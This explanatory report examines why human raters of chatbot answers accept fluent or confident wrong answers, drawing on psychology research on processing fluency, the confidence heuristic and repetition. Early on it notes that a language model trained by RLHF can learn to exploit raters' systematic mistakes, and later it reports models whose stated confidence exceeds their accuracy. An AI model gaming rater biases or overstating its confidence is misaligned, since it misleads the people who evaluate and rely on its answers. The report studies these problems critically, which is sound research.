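# Processing fluency and the confidence heuristic as causes of rater misjudgment

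## What are fluency and the confidence heuristic supposed to explain about raters?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text in answer to a request. The companies and researchers who build these models need to know how good the answers are. Open-ended requests, such as summarising an article or explaining how to make sloe gin, have no answer key, so the builders pay or ask people to judge the answers, for evaluation or for training. These people are called raters or annotators, and they often accept wrong answers.

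Two ideas from cognitive psychology, both older than chatbots, could each explain why a rater accepts a wrong answer that is smoothly written and confident. The first is processing fluency, the felt ease of reading, recognising or understanding a statement. People tend to find a statement truer when it is easier to process. Meeting a statement more than once makes it easier to process, and the rise in its perceived truth after an earlier encounter is called the illusory truth effect. The second idea is the confidence heuristic, in which people take expressed confidence as a sign that the speaker knows. Neither theory grew out of work on raters, and their plausibility doesn't show that anyone has tested them on raters.

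### What raters do

A rater may mark errors, give a score, or choose the better of two answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected error marks and scores for the same 900 texts. They recruited crowdworkers through Prolific, a website for finding online study participants, and showed them news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, two at a time. One group answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text, such as whether it was factually incorrect, went off topic or contradicted itself. A different group scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

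The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were paying attention. When shown a decoy, an answer that belonged to a different request, they rated it below the answer next to it more than 97% of the time. But they agreed much less about whether a model had got a fact wrong than about whether it had refused the request, scoring 0.64 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Factual errors also had little effect on the overall scores, while refusals lowered them most.

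What happens to the judgments afterwards explains why anyone should worry about them. Averaged scores, or a count of how often raters choose one model's answers over another's, become evaluation results. Records of which answer raters chose are preference data, and engineers use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers raters would prefer. In the standard method the reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and engineers adjust it until this formula matches the recorded choices as closely as possible:

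$$P(\text{rater chooses A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the two numbers are equal, A should win half the time; if A's is higher by 2, it should win about 88% of the time. Engineers then train the language model to write answers that get a high *r*, a step called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Only the rater's choice enters the formula, so a rater who picked A because it was right leaves the same record as one who picked A because it sounded right. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of choices, but mistakes that favor the same kind of answer don't, and the language model can learn to write whatever the raters were mistakenly rewarding.

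### When a rating counts as wrong

A misjudgment is a rating that departs from the best available check of the answer, such as passing a false claim as true or marking a true claim as false. Trivia and multiple-choice questions can be checked against an answer key. How-to guides have no such key, and Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each error type themselves, using their marks to estimate the true error rates. They concede that this standard is not strictly unbiased, and they had also designed the study.

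A misjudgment can sometimes be detected without fact-checking. The decoys came from the same models as the other texts, so they should have contained about as many false statements, and the instructions asked raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked the decoys as less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early impression of an answer and let it influence every later mark.

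An overall preference is harder to call wrong, because a rater can like the friendlier of two correct answers without making a mistake. A rater who ranks a false answer above a true one on a factual question has very probably made one.

### Ease, polish, tone and repetition

The word "fluency" causes trouble here, because psychologists and people who evaluate language models mean different things by it.

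*Fluency, prediction and motivation* defines fluency, in the psychological sense, as the subjective experience of ease or effort in mental work such as perceiving, recalling or deciding. It separates perceptual ease (making out the stimulus) from conceptual ease (grasping what it means). Fluency therefore varies between readers, and a cardiologist may easily read a paragraph on arrhythmia that most other people find difficult. Experimenters can also change how easy a statement is to read without changing its wording. In an experiment described in *Processing of veracity cues*, Reber and Schwarz printed some statements in black on white and others in yellow on white.

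Evaluators of language models usually use "fluency" to mean a quality of the writing. *SGM* (2025) told annotators to score grammar, natural phrasing and ease of reading from 1 to 10 and to ignore factual accuracy. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), annotators picked the more fluent of two responses, again leaving accuracy aside. Hosking and colleagues counted only grammatical and spelling mistakes as fluency errors. *ContextBench* (2025) tested whether a computer could stand in for annotators by comparing cross-entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, with ratings by five people on 80 examples. People rated more predictable text as more fluent, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Cross-entropy is computed from the text alone, so it doesn't measure a reader's experience, however well it predicts the ratings.

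"Polish" is a clearer word than "fluency" for grammatical, well-organised, professional-sounding writing. Polish and processing fluency overlap, since good grammar usually makes text easier to read (and the *SGM* guidelines include ease of reading in the definition), but a polished contract can still be tiring to read. Evaluators also disagree about what fluency covers. For example, the prompt for an automated judge in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) excludes "not polished enough" as a fluency defect. A result about "fluency" ratings may therefore concern grammar or polish, and connecting it to ease of reading requires a further argument.

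Assertiveness is how sure a text sounds, whether or not it is accurate. It can vary while the content stays the same. In the human experiment of *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), participants judged which of two texts making the same claim communicated it more confidently. Wording that marks certainty ("I'm sure") is a strengthener, wording that marks doubt ("I think") is a weakener, and a plain statement has neither. A plain statement can still sound confident. Under a prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) for scoring confidence from tone alone, on a scale of 0 to 100, a short answer with no hedge scores close to 100. Assertiveness is also hard to separate from style. When Hosking and colleagues had models write in simple language, raters tended to find the results less assertive.

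Repetition concerns a reader's earlier exposure to a claim. In *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of bias triggers in news, the codebook entry for illusory truth covers a claim repeated at least twice in an article, so that repetition alone makes it seem truer. Returning to the same topic does not count. Hosking and colleagues list repetition among their ten errors, so a rater who notices that an answer repeats itself is supposed to mark it down, even though the illusory truth effect should make the repeated claim seem truer.

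### Why a reader uses such cues at all

Raters can judge an answer's tone just by reading it, but checking its claims takes more work. An answer about a medicine or a tax rule may contain a dozen factual claims, and a rater would have to look up each one to verify them all. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) told its crowdworkers that a study would take about three to four minutes, including a detailed written justification, which seems too short for a dozen look-ups. Hosking and colleagues expect raters to look for shortcuts and to rely on surface properties when facts take more effort to check.

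Psychologists explain reliance on ease less as laziness than as a learned inference. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, compare truth with depth in a drawing. Viewers infer depth from converging lines because the two go together in the ordinary world. Similarly, they argue, readers mostly cannot see whether a statement is true, so they infer it from how easy the statement is to process, having learned that true statements tend to be easier. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, had already proposed that people use ease according to how well it predicts truth in their surroundings. The same reasoning applies to a confident tone. Relying on it is sensible as long as people who sound sure are more often right.

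### How good a cue is a confident tone?

Cue validity is how well a surface sign predicts what the reader wants to know. For tone, it is the share of sure-sounding answers that are right. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and it sounds sure on 90% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. It therefore sounds sure on 630 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so 84% of its sure-sounding answers are right. Only 28% of its unsure-sounding answers are right (70 out of 250). A reader who accepts the sure-sounding answers and rejects the rest would judge 810 of the 1,000 correctly.

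Now suppose that the model comes to sound sure on 95% of its answers, right and wrong alike, and knows no more than before.

| Invented model, 1,000 answers, 700 right | Sure and right | Sure and wrong | Sure-sounding answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds sure on 90% of right, 40% of wrong | 630 | 120 | 84% |
| Sounds sure on 95% of both | 665 | 285 | 70% |

The second figure equals the model's overall accuracy, so tone no longer helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader who still assumes that answers that sound sure are 84% accurate trusts them too much, and one who accepts them all now accepts 285 wrong answers instead of 120. The model is no less accurate than before, and the reader's habit of trusting such answers was a good one when it formed.

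Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had three models answer multiple-choice questions in five languages, with a phrase in each answer to mark how certain the model was. Of the strongly worded answers, 15% were wrong for GPT-4o, 39% for Llama 3.1 70B and 49% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o was at least slightly more accurate when the wording was strong. The two Llama models were about equally accurate whatever the wording, as in the lower row of the table. These are 2024 models, and the researchers prompted them to use such phrases, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a current chatbot sounds without that prompting.

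Work on newer models mostly asks a neighbouring question, whether wording tracks the model's own confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, took 13 models and asked each the same questions repeatedly. They counted the model as confident in a sentence to the extent that its other answers did not contradict it, then averaged that confidence for every phrase of the "I think" or "it is likely" type. The averages sat close together. Their spread was 16% of the mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so knowing which phrase the model used says little about how consistent it was. (Consistency isn't truth, of course, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.)

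Confidence stated as a number can also mislead. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models a small chart-reading quiz of 34 questions, each in three variants. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84% right and its stated confidence averaged 98 out of 100, while Anthropic's Fable 5 got 97% right and its stated confidence averaged 89. Anyone choosing between the two by stated confidence would have picked the less accurate model.

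### Three levels of evidence

Claims about raters draw on experiments of three sorts, which do not substitute for one another.

Experiments on raters have people score model answers or mark errors from a list, then compare the ratings with some check. The best-known finding of one such study, by Hosking and colleagues, is that crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the model wrote assertively.

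Experiments on chatbot users test whether people act on what a model tells them. Rathi and colleagues also ran one, using 60 of the hardest geography questions from a trivia site. They showed bilingual participants a question with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up. This differs from rating because the participants never inspected an answer for faults, and raters seldom decide whether to rely on one.

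Psychology experiments that don't use model text usually test single sentences. In a study by Unkelbach and colleagues, 59 Heidelberg students read 60 statements for 3.5 seconds each, did something else for 15 minutes, then judged 120 statements as true or false, half of which they had already read. The researchers had pretested the statements, such as "A Wobbler is a bait used for fishing", so that most people would not know whether they were true. This design gives researchers excellent control over what is true and what participants have seen before, but it leaves out nearly everything about rating, including the long answer, the request it responds to, the second answer beside it, and the instruction to look for errors.

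Papers about language models often cite evidence from one of these levels to support claims about another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), for instance, cites Reber and Schwarz, among others, on processing fluency to explain why people mistake articulate model text for valid text. Reber and Schwarz varied the colour of the ink. To extend their result to paid raters who accept well-written wrong answers, one experiment would have to vary the prose instead of the ink, and another would have to test raters instead of students.

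## Why do statements that are easier to process seem truer?

According to the fluency account of truth judgments, readers feel how easy or hard a statement is to read. Clear type, a simple sentence, knowledge of the subject or an earlier encounter with the claim could all make reading feel easy, and readers mostly cannot tell which of them did. When asked whether the statement is true, they treat the feeling of ease as if it were evidence and lean towards yes.

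The first experiment to test whether statements that are easier to process seem truer included the statement "Osorno is in Chile". A reader who has never heard of Osorno has to guess. Dark blue letters on a white screen are slightly easier to read than pale yellow ones, and according to the fluency account, that ease leads some readers to guess "true". A reader who knows the cities of Chile doesn't have to guess, so the colour should make no difference to her. The effect should therefore be strongest among raters who can't check the answer in front of them.

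The feeling of ease can affect judgments other than truth. Unkelbach and colleagues list experiments in which ease made people like something more or judge it brighter or darker, depending on the question. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (2017) summarises an experiment by Song and Schwarz in which people who read exercise instructions in an unclear font expected the exercise to take more time and skill than people who read them in a clear font.

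Psychologists disagree about why easy statements seem truer. Reber and Schwarz suggested that easy statements feel familiar, and that people take familiar statements to be probably true. Unkelbach thinks people learn a direct link between ease and truth. A third possibility is that ease is pleasant and people judge pleasant statements to be true. Unkelbach and colleagues tested this with 60 made-up statements, each in a pleasant and an unpleasant version (for example, that the divorce rate in Granada is lower, or higher, than in the rest of Spain). On a scale from 0 to 100, students' truth ratings averaged 54 for the pleasant versions and 53 for the unpleasant ones. Individual students did rate the statements they found more pleasant as slightly truer, but in two further experiments pleasantness didn't explain why repeated statements seemed truer than new ones.

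### Changing the ease and keeping the claim

Testing this account requires making a statement easier to process without changing what it claims. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, did this by varying the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", sixteen about well-known cities and sixteen about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in highly visible blue or red and others in less visible green, yellow or light blue. Participants judged the less visible statements true at about chance level, and the highly visible ones true more often than chance. Reber and Schwarz concluded that ease of processing affects judged truth even when people have not seen the statement before.

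The effect was small. *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) puts Reber and Schwarz's result at *d* = 0.13, meaning that the average scores for easy and hard statements differed by 0.13 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score for the easy statements is at about the 55th percentile of the scores for the hard ones, compared with the 50th if there were no difference.

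An experiment on rhyme is a little closer to what raters read than one on colour, because rhyme is part of language. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, asked people how accurately various sayings describe human behaviour. People saw either an original rhyming saying, such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", or the same saying with "unmasks" in place of "reveals", and they judged the rhyming versions more accurate. The sayings had to be unfamiliar, because McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) had noted that American students find a well-known saying more accurate than a new sentence making the same claim. According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, the researchers collected 30 sayings that neither they nor their participants knew, and replaced each last word with a synonym. Coglode's *Rhyming statements that you hear, they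 are seen as more sincere*, a commercial summary of the study, puts the sample at 100 people.

Ease of processing is the usual explanation for the rhyme result, but not the only one. A rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and readers may consciously reason that proverbs last because they contain some truth. Synonyms are also rarely exact ("reveals" and "unmasks" differ slightly in tone), although these differences should average out over 30 sayings.

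Of the three, needlessly complex wording is the closest to a model's answer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) took texts such as application essays and replaced ordinary words with longer ones from a thesaurus. Readers judged the writers of the wordier versions to be less intelligent, and he attributed this to how hard the texts were to read. A difficult font had a similar effect. But a reader can think an author clever and a claim false, or the reverse, so it is an assumption, though a fairly natural one, that harder wording also makes claims less believable.

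### Learning to read ease the other way

If people trust statements that are easy to process because they have learned that such statements tend to be true, they should be able to learn the opposite. Unkelbach tested this in 2007. As Silva and colleagues describe the procedure, participants first judged statements whose truth was easy to determine, such as "Aristotle was a Japanese philosopher", and learned after each answer whether they were right. Every true statement appeared in a faint colour and every false one in a strong colour, so the statements that were easier to read were the false ones. Participants then judged statements whose truth was hard to determine, such as "Methuselah was the grandfather of Noah", without feedback. They called the faint statements true more often than the strong ones.

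A reversal like this fits the idea that readers interpret ease according to experience, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that easy statements automatically seem true. Unkelbach also reported that the training carried over to repetition, so that people trained on colour came to judge new statements truer than ones they had seen earlier. This would mean that readers have a single feeling of ease, whatever produces it.

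Silva and colleagues repeated the procedure and found that training reversed the effect of colour but not that of repetition. In their second experiment, with usable data from 47 Portuguese undergraduates, one group learned that strong colours went with truth and the other that they went with falsehood. Everyone then judged hard statements without feedback. When the reported rates for true and false statements are averaged, the first group called about 58% of the strongly coloured statements true and 53% of the faint ones, while the second group called about 62% and 69% true. This agrees with Unkelbach's finding. But half of the statements were also repeats from an earlier phase, and both groups were still more likely to call these true, the second group even more so than the first. In a separate experiment with 45 students, training people directly that repeated statements were false did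 not reverse this tendency either.

These samples are small, and the key comparison in the 45-student experiment only just reached significance (*p* = 0.039). Still, the two experiments agree, and they cast doubt on whether results about colour apply to every other source of processing ease.

### Is ease a sensible cue?

Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argued that it is reasonable to trust ease of processing because it is correlated with truth in everyday life. Silva and colleagues collect several reasons to believe this. People mostly say what they believe to be true, so true claims circulate more than false ones. A fact also has only one true version but many possible false ones. If the ice cream cone dates from 1924, wrong answers will be spread over 1936, 1955 and other years, so no single wrong date will come up as often as the right one. Finally, people respond faster to true statements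 than to false ones.

The first two reasons are about how often a reader meets a claim, so they justify trusting a claim that is easy to process because it is familiar, but not one that is easy because it is in dark blue. This is why Silva and colleagues expected repetition to be harder to unlearn than colour. The third reason may not apply when the reader doesn't know the answer, which is the only case in which the cue would help. In the second group of Silva and colleagues' 47 students, people answered the true training statements in 2.8 seconds on average and the false ones in 3.1, even though the true ones were in the fainter colours. But the training statements were like "A guitar is a string instrument", which people find easy because they already know them.

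Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, did measure how well ease predicts something, though the something was size and wealth. They showed 160 students in Basel the names of American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires, and timed how long each student took to say whether the name was familiar. They then took pairs of names that a student recognised and asked whether the faster one also ranked higher, as the larger city or the richer athlete. If *R* is the number of pairs for which this rule gives the right answer and *W* the number for which it gives the wrong one, the validity of the cue is

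$$v = \frac{R}{R + W}$$

and 0.5 is what coin-tossing would achieve. The validities ran from 0.58 for companies and music artists to 0.66 for cities. So a student who picked the city whose name came to mind faster would have been right about two times in three. The explanation is that newspapers mention large cities more often and people recognise often-mentioned names faster. Hertwig and colleagues point out that the chain can break, for instance when a name comes quickly only because one heard it this morning.

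In a further study, 80 Berlin students judged which of two named things was larger or more successful. When they recognised both names, their choices agreed with the speed rule in 63% to 74% of cases, depending on the kind of name. They may have relied on knowledge rather than speed, since people also tend to know more about the names they recognise quickly. Hertwig and colleagues manipulated ease directly in a last experiment, and the results support the view that ease itself influences choices.

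The same calculation for truth would pair true statements with false ones and count how often the true one was easier to read. In 2008 hardly anyone had done anything like this for any kind of ease. Hertwig and colleagues checked that impression with two leading researchers, Winkielman and Unkelbach, who both agreed. At that point, the case that ease is a good guide to truth rested mostly on arguments about what the world is probably like.

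### What replication did to the contrast effect

The evidence is weakest for the effect that started this research, reported by Reber and Schwarz. Silva and colleagues compare several later experiments with theirs. Parks and Toth (2006) set statements in type that was easy or hard to read, and neither of their main comparisons reached significance, though people who found a statement familiar also tended to believe it. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found a larger effect when they tested a different idea, that ease matters when it is unexpected, as when one clearly legible statement follows several faint ones. Unkelbach's effects were larger still, but they came from the experiment in which colour had just predicted truth perfectly, which probably explains much of their size.

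Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce the surprise result in two online studies, one of them preregistered. They varied how many faint or clear statements came in a row, and in one condition had participants calibrate the colours first because their screens differed. Neither clear lettering nor an unexpected switch to it made statements seem truer. Participants did read the clear statements faster, so the colours did affect ease of reading. Aktepe and Heck then combined their data with the published studies and concluded that the effect of contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

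| Study | What made some statements easier | Size of the effect on judged truth |
|---|---|---|
| Reber and Schwarz | Colour contrast | *d* = 0.13 |
| Parks and Toth | Readable type | No significant main effect; *d* = 0.12 for an interaction |
| Hansen and colleagues | Colour contrast, with surprising switches | *d* = 0.51 |
| Unkelbach, second experiment | Colour contrast, after training with feedback | *d* = 1.09 to 1.65 |
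| Aktepe and Heck | Colour contrast, with surprising switches | No effect in either study |

A defender of the account could reply that the theory concerns felt ease, and a difference in reading speed may be too slight to feel. Hertwig and colleagues tested something similar when they asked people which of two names they had recognised faster. People were right 53% of the time when the gap was under a tenth of a second, hardly better than guessing, and at least 86% of the time when it was over seven tenths. The reply is reasonable, but if people feel only large differences in ease, experiments with small differences can't support the account or count against it, and most contrast experiments use small ones.

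The evidence on photographs is mixed. *The photo-truthiness effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) describes research in which people were more likely to call a claim true when it appeared with a related picture that proved nothing about it. The proposed explanation is that the picture brings related ideas to mind and makes the claim easier to grasp. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020), such pictures made no difference. Participants also knew whether each statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source, and of the two, only the source affected their judgments. The researchers could only speculate about why, but one possibility is that ease matters less when a reader has better information. That would make it harder to apply the account to raters, who usually have other information, including the question, general knowledge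 and often a second answer to compare, although none of it necessarily settles whether a claim is true.

### When readers notice where the ease comes from

On this account, readers misinterpret ease of processing because they don't know its source, so pointing out the source should weaken the effect. The advantage of rhyming sayings did shrink when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh encouraged people to distinguish a saying's form from its meaning. Oppenheimer printed a text with so little toner that anyone could see why it was hard to read. His readers overcorrected and judged the author more favourably than readers of the normal print did.

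Unkelbach and colleagues' comparison to drawings explains how this is possible. A viewer who learns that a drawing is flat still sees depth, but no longer has to act on the impression. A rater who knows that an answer reads well only because a machine wrote it might discount ease in the same way. But good prose is a much less obvious cause of ease than missing toner is of difficulty, since good prose doesn't look like an accident and most readers consider clarity a merit.

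Repetition, which the next section covers, has by far the best record of any way to make a statement easier to process. A meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, cited by Silva and colleagues, covered 70 studies and put the effect at *d* = 0.49. But repetition is one of the least controlled tests of whether ease itself causes belief, because readers may also remember a repeated statement. Rhyme and wording have held up better than colour and type, in that this report cites no failure for them as direct as Aktepe and Heck's. However, they have been tested in far fewer experiments than repetition, and Oppenheimer's experiments measured opinions of authors, not belief in statements. Colour contrast changes ease with the fewest other differences, but it now looks doubtful as a cause of belief.

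### Two predictions about complex wording

This account predicts that raters will believe an answer more when it is simply worded, whether or not it is true. They should believe "Heavy drinking can make the heart beat irregularly" more than "Excessive ethanol ingestion may precipitate cardiac arrhythmia", although the two make the same claim and are equally accurate. They should also believe "Antibiotics cure the flu" more than "Antibacterial pharmacotherapy is curative in influenza infection", although both are false. Signal detection theory separates how well a person tells wrong answers from right ones (sensitivity) from how much evidence the person needs before calling an answer wrong (the criterion). Simple wording should shift the criterion, so raters would pass more answers, both right and wrong, when the wording is simple.

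The rival prediction is that raters will believe the complex version more, because technical vocabulary is a cue to expertise. Doctors are more likely to write "arrhythmia" than people who know little about hearts. Oppenheimer reported that a majority of undergraduates admitted to choosing complicated words to seem intelligent. His experiments suggest that doing so makes writers seem less intelligent, but his readers were judging essays, where long words can look like showing off. Raters reading an answer about heart disease may instead take long words as a sign of medical training.

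The two predictions can test the simplest version of the fluency account, but Unkelbach's version is harder to test. If readers interpret ease by what they have learned, then a reader who has learned that experts are hard to follow should take difficulty as a sign of truth, at least on expert subjects. Either result would then fit his theory, so finding only that raters prefer simple or complex answers wouldn't tell us much about why. A useful experiment would also measure how easy each answer felt, by asking raters or timing them, and how expert the writer seemed. If raters found the complex answer harder to read but still believed it more, the simple fluency prediction would be wrong for that kind of text.

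Such an experiment also has to include wrong answers and report results for them separately, because simple wording may help raters understand a claim well enough to see that it is false. Someone who would immediately reject "Antibiotics cure the flu" could accept the longer version because they don't clearly understand it. Complex wording would then lead raters to accept more false answers even if it impressed no one. That would be a loss of sensitivity, which neither prediction is about. Hosking and colleagues had models write in both simple and complex language and compared raters' error marks with their own, a comparison best discussed with their results on assertiveness.

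## Does repetition make a claim seem truer, and has this been tested on raters?

People in psychology experiments tend to rate a claim as truer when they have encountered it before. None of the studies discussed below repeated a language model's claims to raters or chatbot users, so it is only a prediction that repetition misleads raters. That prediction may not hold, because some of the conditions that weaken the effect in the laboratory also apply to raters.

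### The effect in the laboratory

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students in three sessions, two weeks apart, how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements covered politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and sounded plausible, but few students would have known whether they were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* gives an example of a false statement, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Some statements appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the others stayed the same.

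Most later experiments use the design of Unkelbach and colleagues' Heidelberg study, in which people read some statements first and later judge a mix of old and new ones. The first task is often unrelated to truth, such as rating how interesting each statement is. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pointed out that researchers can measure the effect by comparing ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, or by comparing repeated statements with new ones. Their meta-analysis put the effect at *d* = 0.39 by the first measure and *d* = 0.50 by the second, according to *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021). Henderson and colleagues count 51 studies in the meta-analysis, whereas Silva and colleagues give 70.

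Henderson and colleagues had planned to update these figures but decided that they couldn't. Calculating *d* requires standard deviations, which 23 of the 51 studies had not reported, so Dechêne and colleagues had filled the gaps with an estimate from the other studies. If the more careful studies were also the ones that reported standard deviations, the filled-in values would make the effect look too large.

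Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which can happen when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated the effect at *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44 (*g* is *d* adjusted for small samples). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating of a repeated statement is higher than about 64% of the ratings of new ones. They also had to fill in many missing standard deviations, but the estimate stayed between 0.35 and 0.44 whichever values they used. The effect is probably smaller than psychologists once thought, but the evidence for it is much stronger than the evidence for the effect of colour contrast.

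The effect also varies a lot between studies. It was 0.41 for ordinary statements and 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues suggest that the look of a social media post may make readers more wary. Instructions to look for errors might also make raters more wary.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that repetition made false statements more believable even to people who knew the right answer. For example, reading twice that the Atlantic is the largest ocean could make the claim seem truer to someone who knows that the Pacific is. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports a similar effect on people whose views the claims contradicted. The effect is less reliable for extremely implausible statements.

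### Why would repetition make a claim seem true?

The usual explanation is that a repeated statement seems truer because it is easier to process. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) supports part of this account with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until it reaches a threshold for "true" or "false". People read repeated questions faster and started closer to the "true" threshold. When the analysis included reading time as well as answering time, evidence for "true" also built up faster for repeated questions.

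Repetition would make a rater more inclined to judge claims true without making her better at telling true claims from false ones. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33, and the difference was not significant.

Another explanation is familiarity, meaning that readers may remember seeing a claim before and count that as support for it. Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, argue that both explanations are right, and that repetition works partly through recollection, which people control, and partly through ease of processing, which acts automatically.

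A newer explanation, the referential theory, is that a statement seems true when its parts fit together well in memory. Reading "Porto lies north of Lisbon" activates what a reader knows about the two cities and strengthens the connection between them. Under this theory, repetition should make a claim seem truer only if the meaning stays the same. Reading "Lisbon lies north of Porto", which uses the same words, should not make someone more inclined to believe the original sentence.

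Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a statement in other words made it seem truer by at least as much as repeating it word for word (0.63 against 0.36, though only 16 of their 366 effects came from paraphrases and the difference was not reliable). This helps narrow down the explanations, because ease of understanding and links between ideas can account for it, but the ease of making out familiar letters can't. Silva and colleagues found that training reversed the effect of colour but not of repetition, which also suggests that repetition involves more than ease. For raters, the paraphrase result matters more than what causes it, because two answers from a language model rarely share whole sentences but often share claims.

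### Does judging truth the first time remove the effect?

Unlike most participants in these experiments, raters are asked to judge answers from the start. Repetition may not make a statement seem truer to people who judge whether it is true when they first read it.

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, tested this on 1,000 people whom they recruited through Prolific. Each person rated 32 statements, such as "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches", and then rated another 32, half of which were repeats. Every rating was on a scale from 1 to 6 and concerned one of four qualities: truth, interest, importance or how cheerful the statement was. The researchers then related the average rating *r* of a statement among people who had not seen it to its average *r′* among people who had:

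$$r' = r + \text{offset} + \text{tilt} \times (r - 3.5)$$

The offset is the gain for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt is how much the gain changes as statements start out more believable. When people had first rated something other than truth, the offset for truth was 0.26 and the tilt was −0.15. A statement that newcomers rated at 2 would therefore rise to about 2.5, while one they rated at 5 would stay at about 5. When people had rated truth the first time, the offset was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

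Repetition did not raise ratings of interest, importance or cheerfulness. This suggests repetition would raise a rater's overall score for an answer only by making the answer seem truer.

*An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* (Brashier, Eliseev and Marsh, 2020) tested whether this protection depends on knowledge. In the third experiment, 68 students at Duke University first rated statements for either interest or truth, then rated the truth of old and new statements from 1 to 6. Some falsehoods contradicted well-known facts ("The fastest land animal is the leopard") and others contradicted obscure ones ("Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett"). A final quiz showed which of the facts each student knew. The table gives the average truth ratings of the falsehoods.

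| First task | Student knew the fact: repeated | Student knew the fact: new | Student didn't know: repeated | Student didn't know: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate interest | 2.95 | 2.66 | 4.07 | 3.93 |
| Rate truth | 2.32 | 2.44 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

Judging truth first removed the effect for falsehoods that students could refute (the remaining gap, 2.32 against 2.44, is not significant), but did not reduce it for those they couldn't. Brashier and colleagues think judging truth makes people draw on what they know, which helps only if they know something relevant.

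Across all the studies Ye and colleagues collected, the effect of repetition was 0.10 when people judged truth at first exposure (the confidence interval includes zero), 0.42 when they did an unrelated task and 0.47 when they only read or listened. Ye and colleagues add that the protection from judging truth at first exposure seems to wear off after about two days. Brashier and colleagues still found it at two days in their fourth experiment, so the two reports may not conflict, but neither shows that it lasts for weeks. Hasher and colleagues' students judged truth in every session, and repetition still raised their ratings. However, the statements were obscure and two weeks passed between sessions, and either is a reason to expect little protection.

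Raters who mark factual errors are like the students who judged truth first, at least for claims they know something about. But the false claims they accept are mostly ones they don't know to be false, and judging truth doesn't seem to help with these. Raters also usually give one mark to a whole answer, so they may read most of its claims without deciding whether each is true. Raters who score overall quality by their own criteria, as one group did in Hosking and colleagues' study, may not think much about truth.

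### Do warnings help?

Rating instructions often tell people that answers may contain errors, and psychologists disagree about what such warnings do. Brashier and colleagues cite work by Jalbert, Newman and Schwarz in which a warning halved the effect of repetition. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, also concluded that warnings make people more sceptical when they first read a statement and reduce how much truer it seems when repeated.

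Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of repetition when researchers had warned people before the first reading (0.34) and when they hadn't (0.44). A warning just before the truth judgments made no difference either. But many papers don't report whether participants received a warning, and Ye and colleagues could establish this for the first reading in only 204 of their 366 effects. Their null result is therefore weak evidence against the experiments that tested warnings directly, in which a general warning reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

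Information about particular claims has a larger effect. When corrective feedback, an unreliable source or another cue indicated at first exposure that a statement was false, people later judged it less true than new statements (*g* = −0.18). Raters don't get this information if nobody corrects their decisions.

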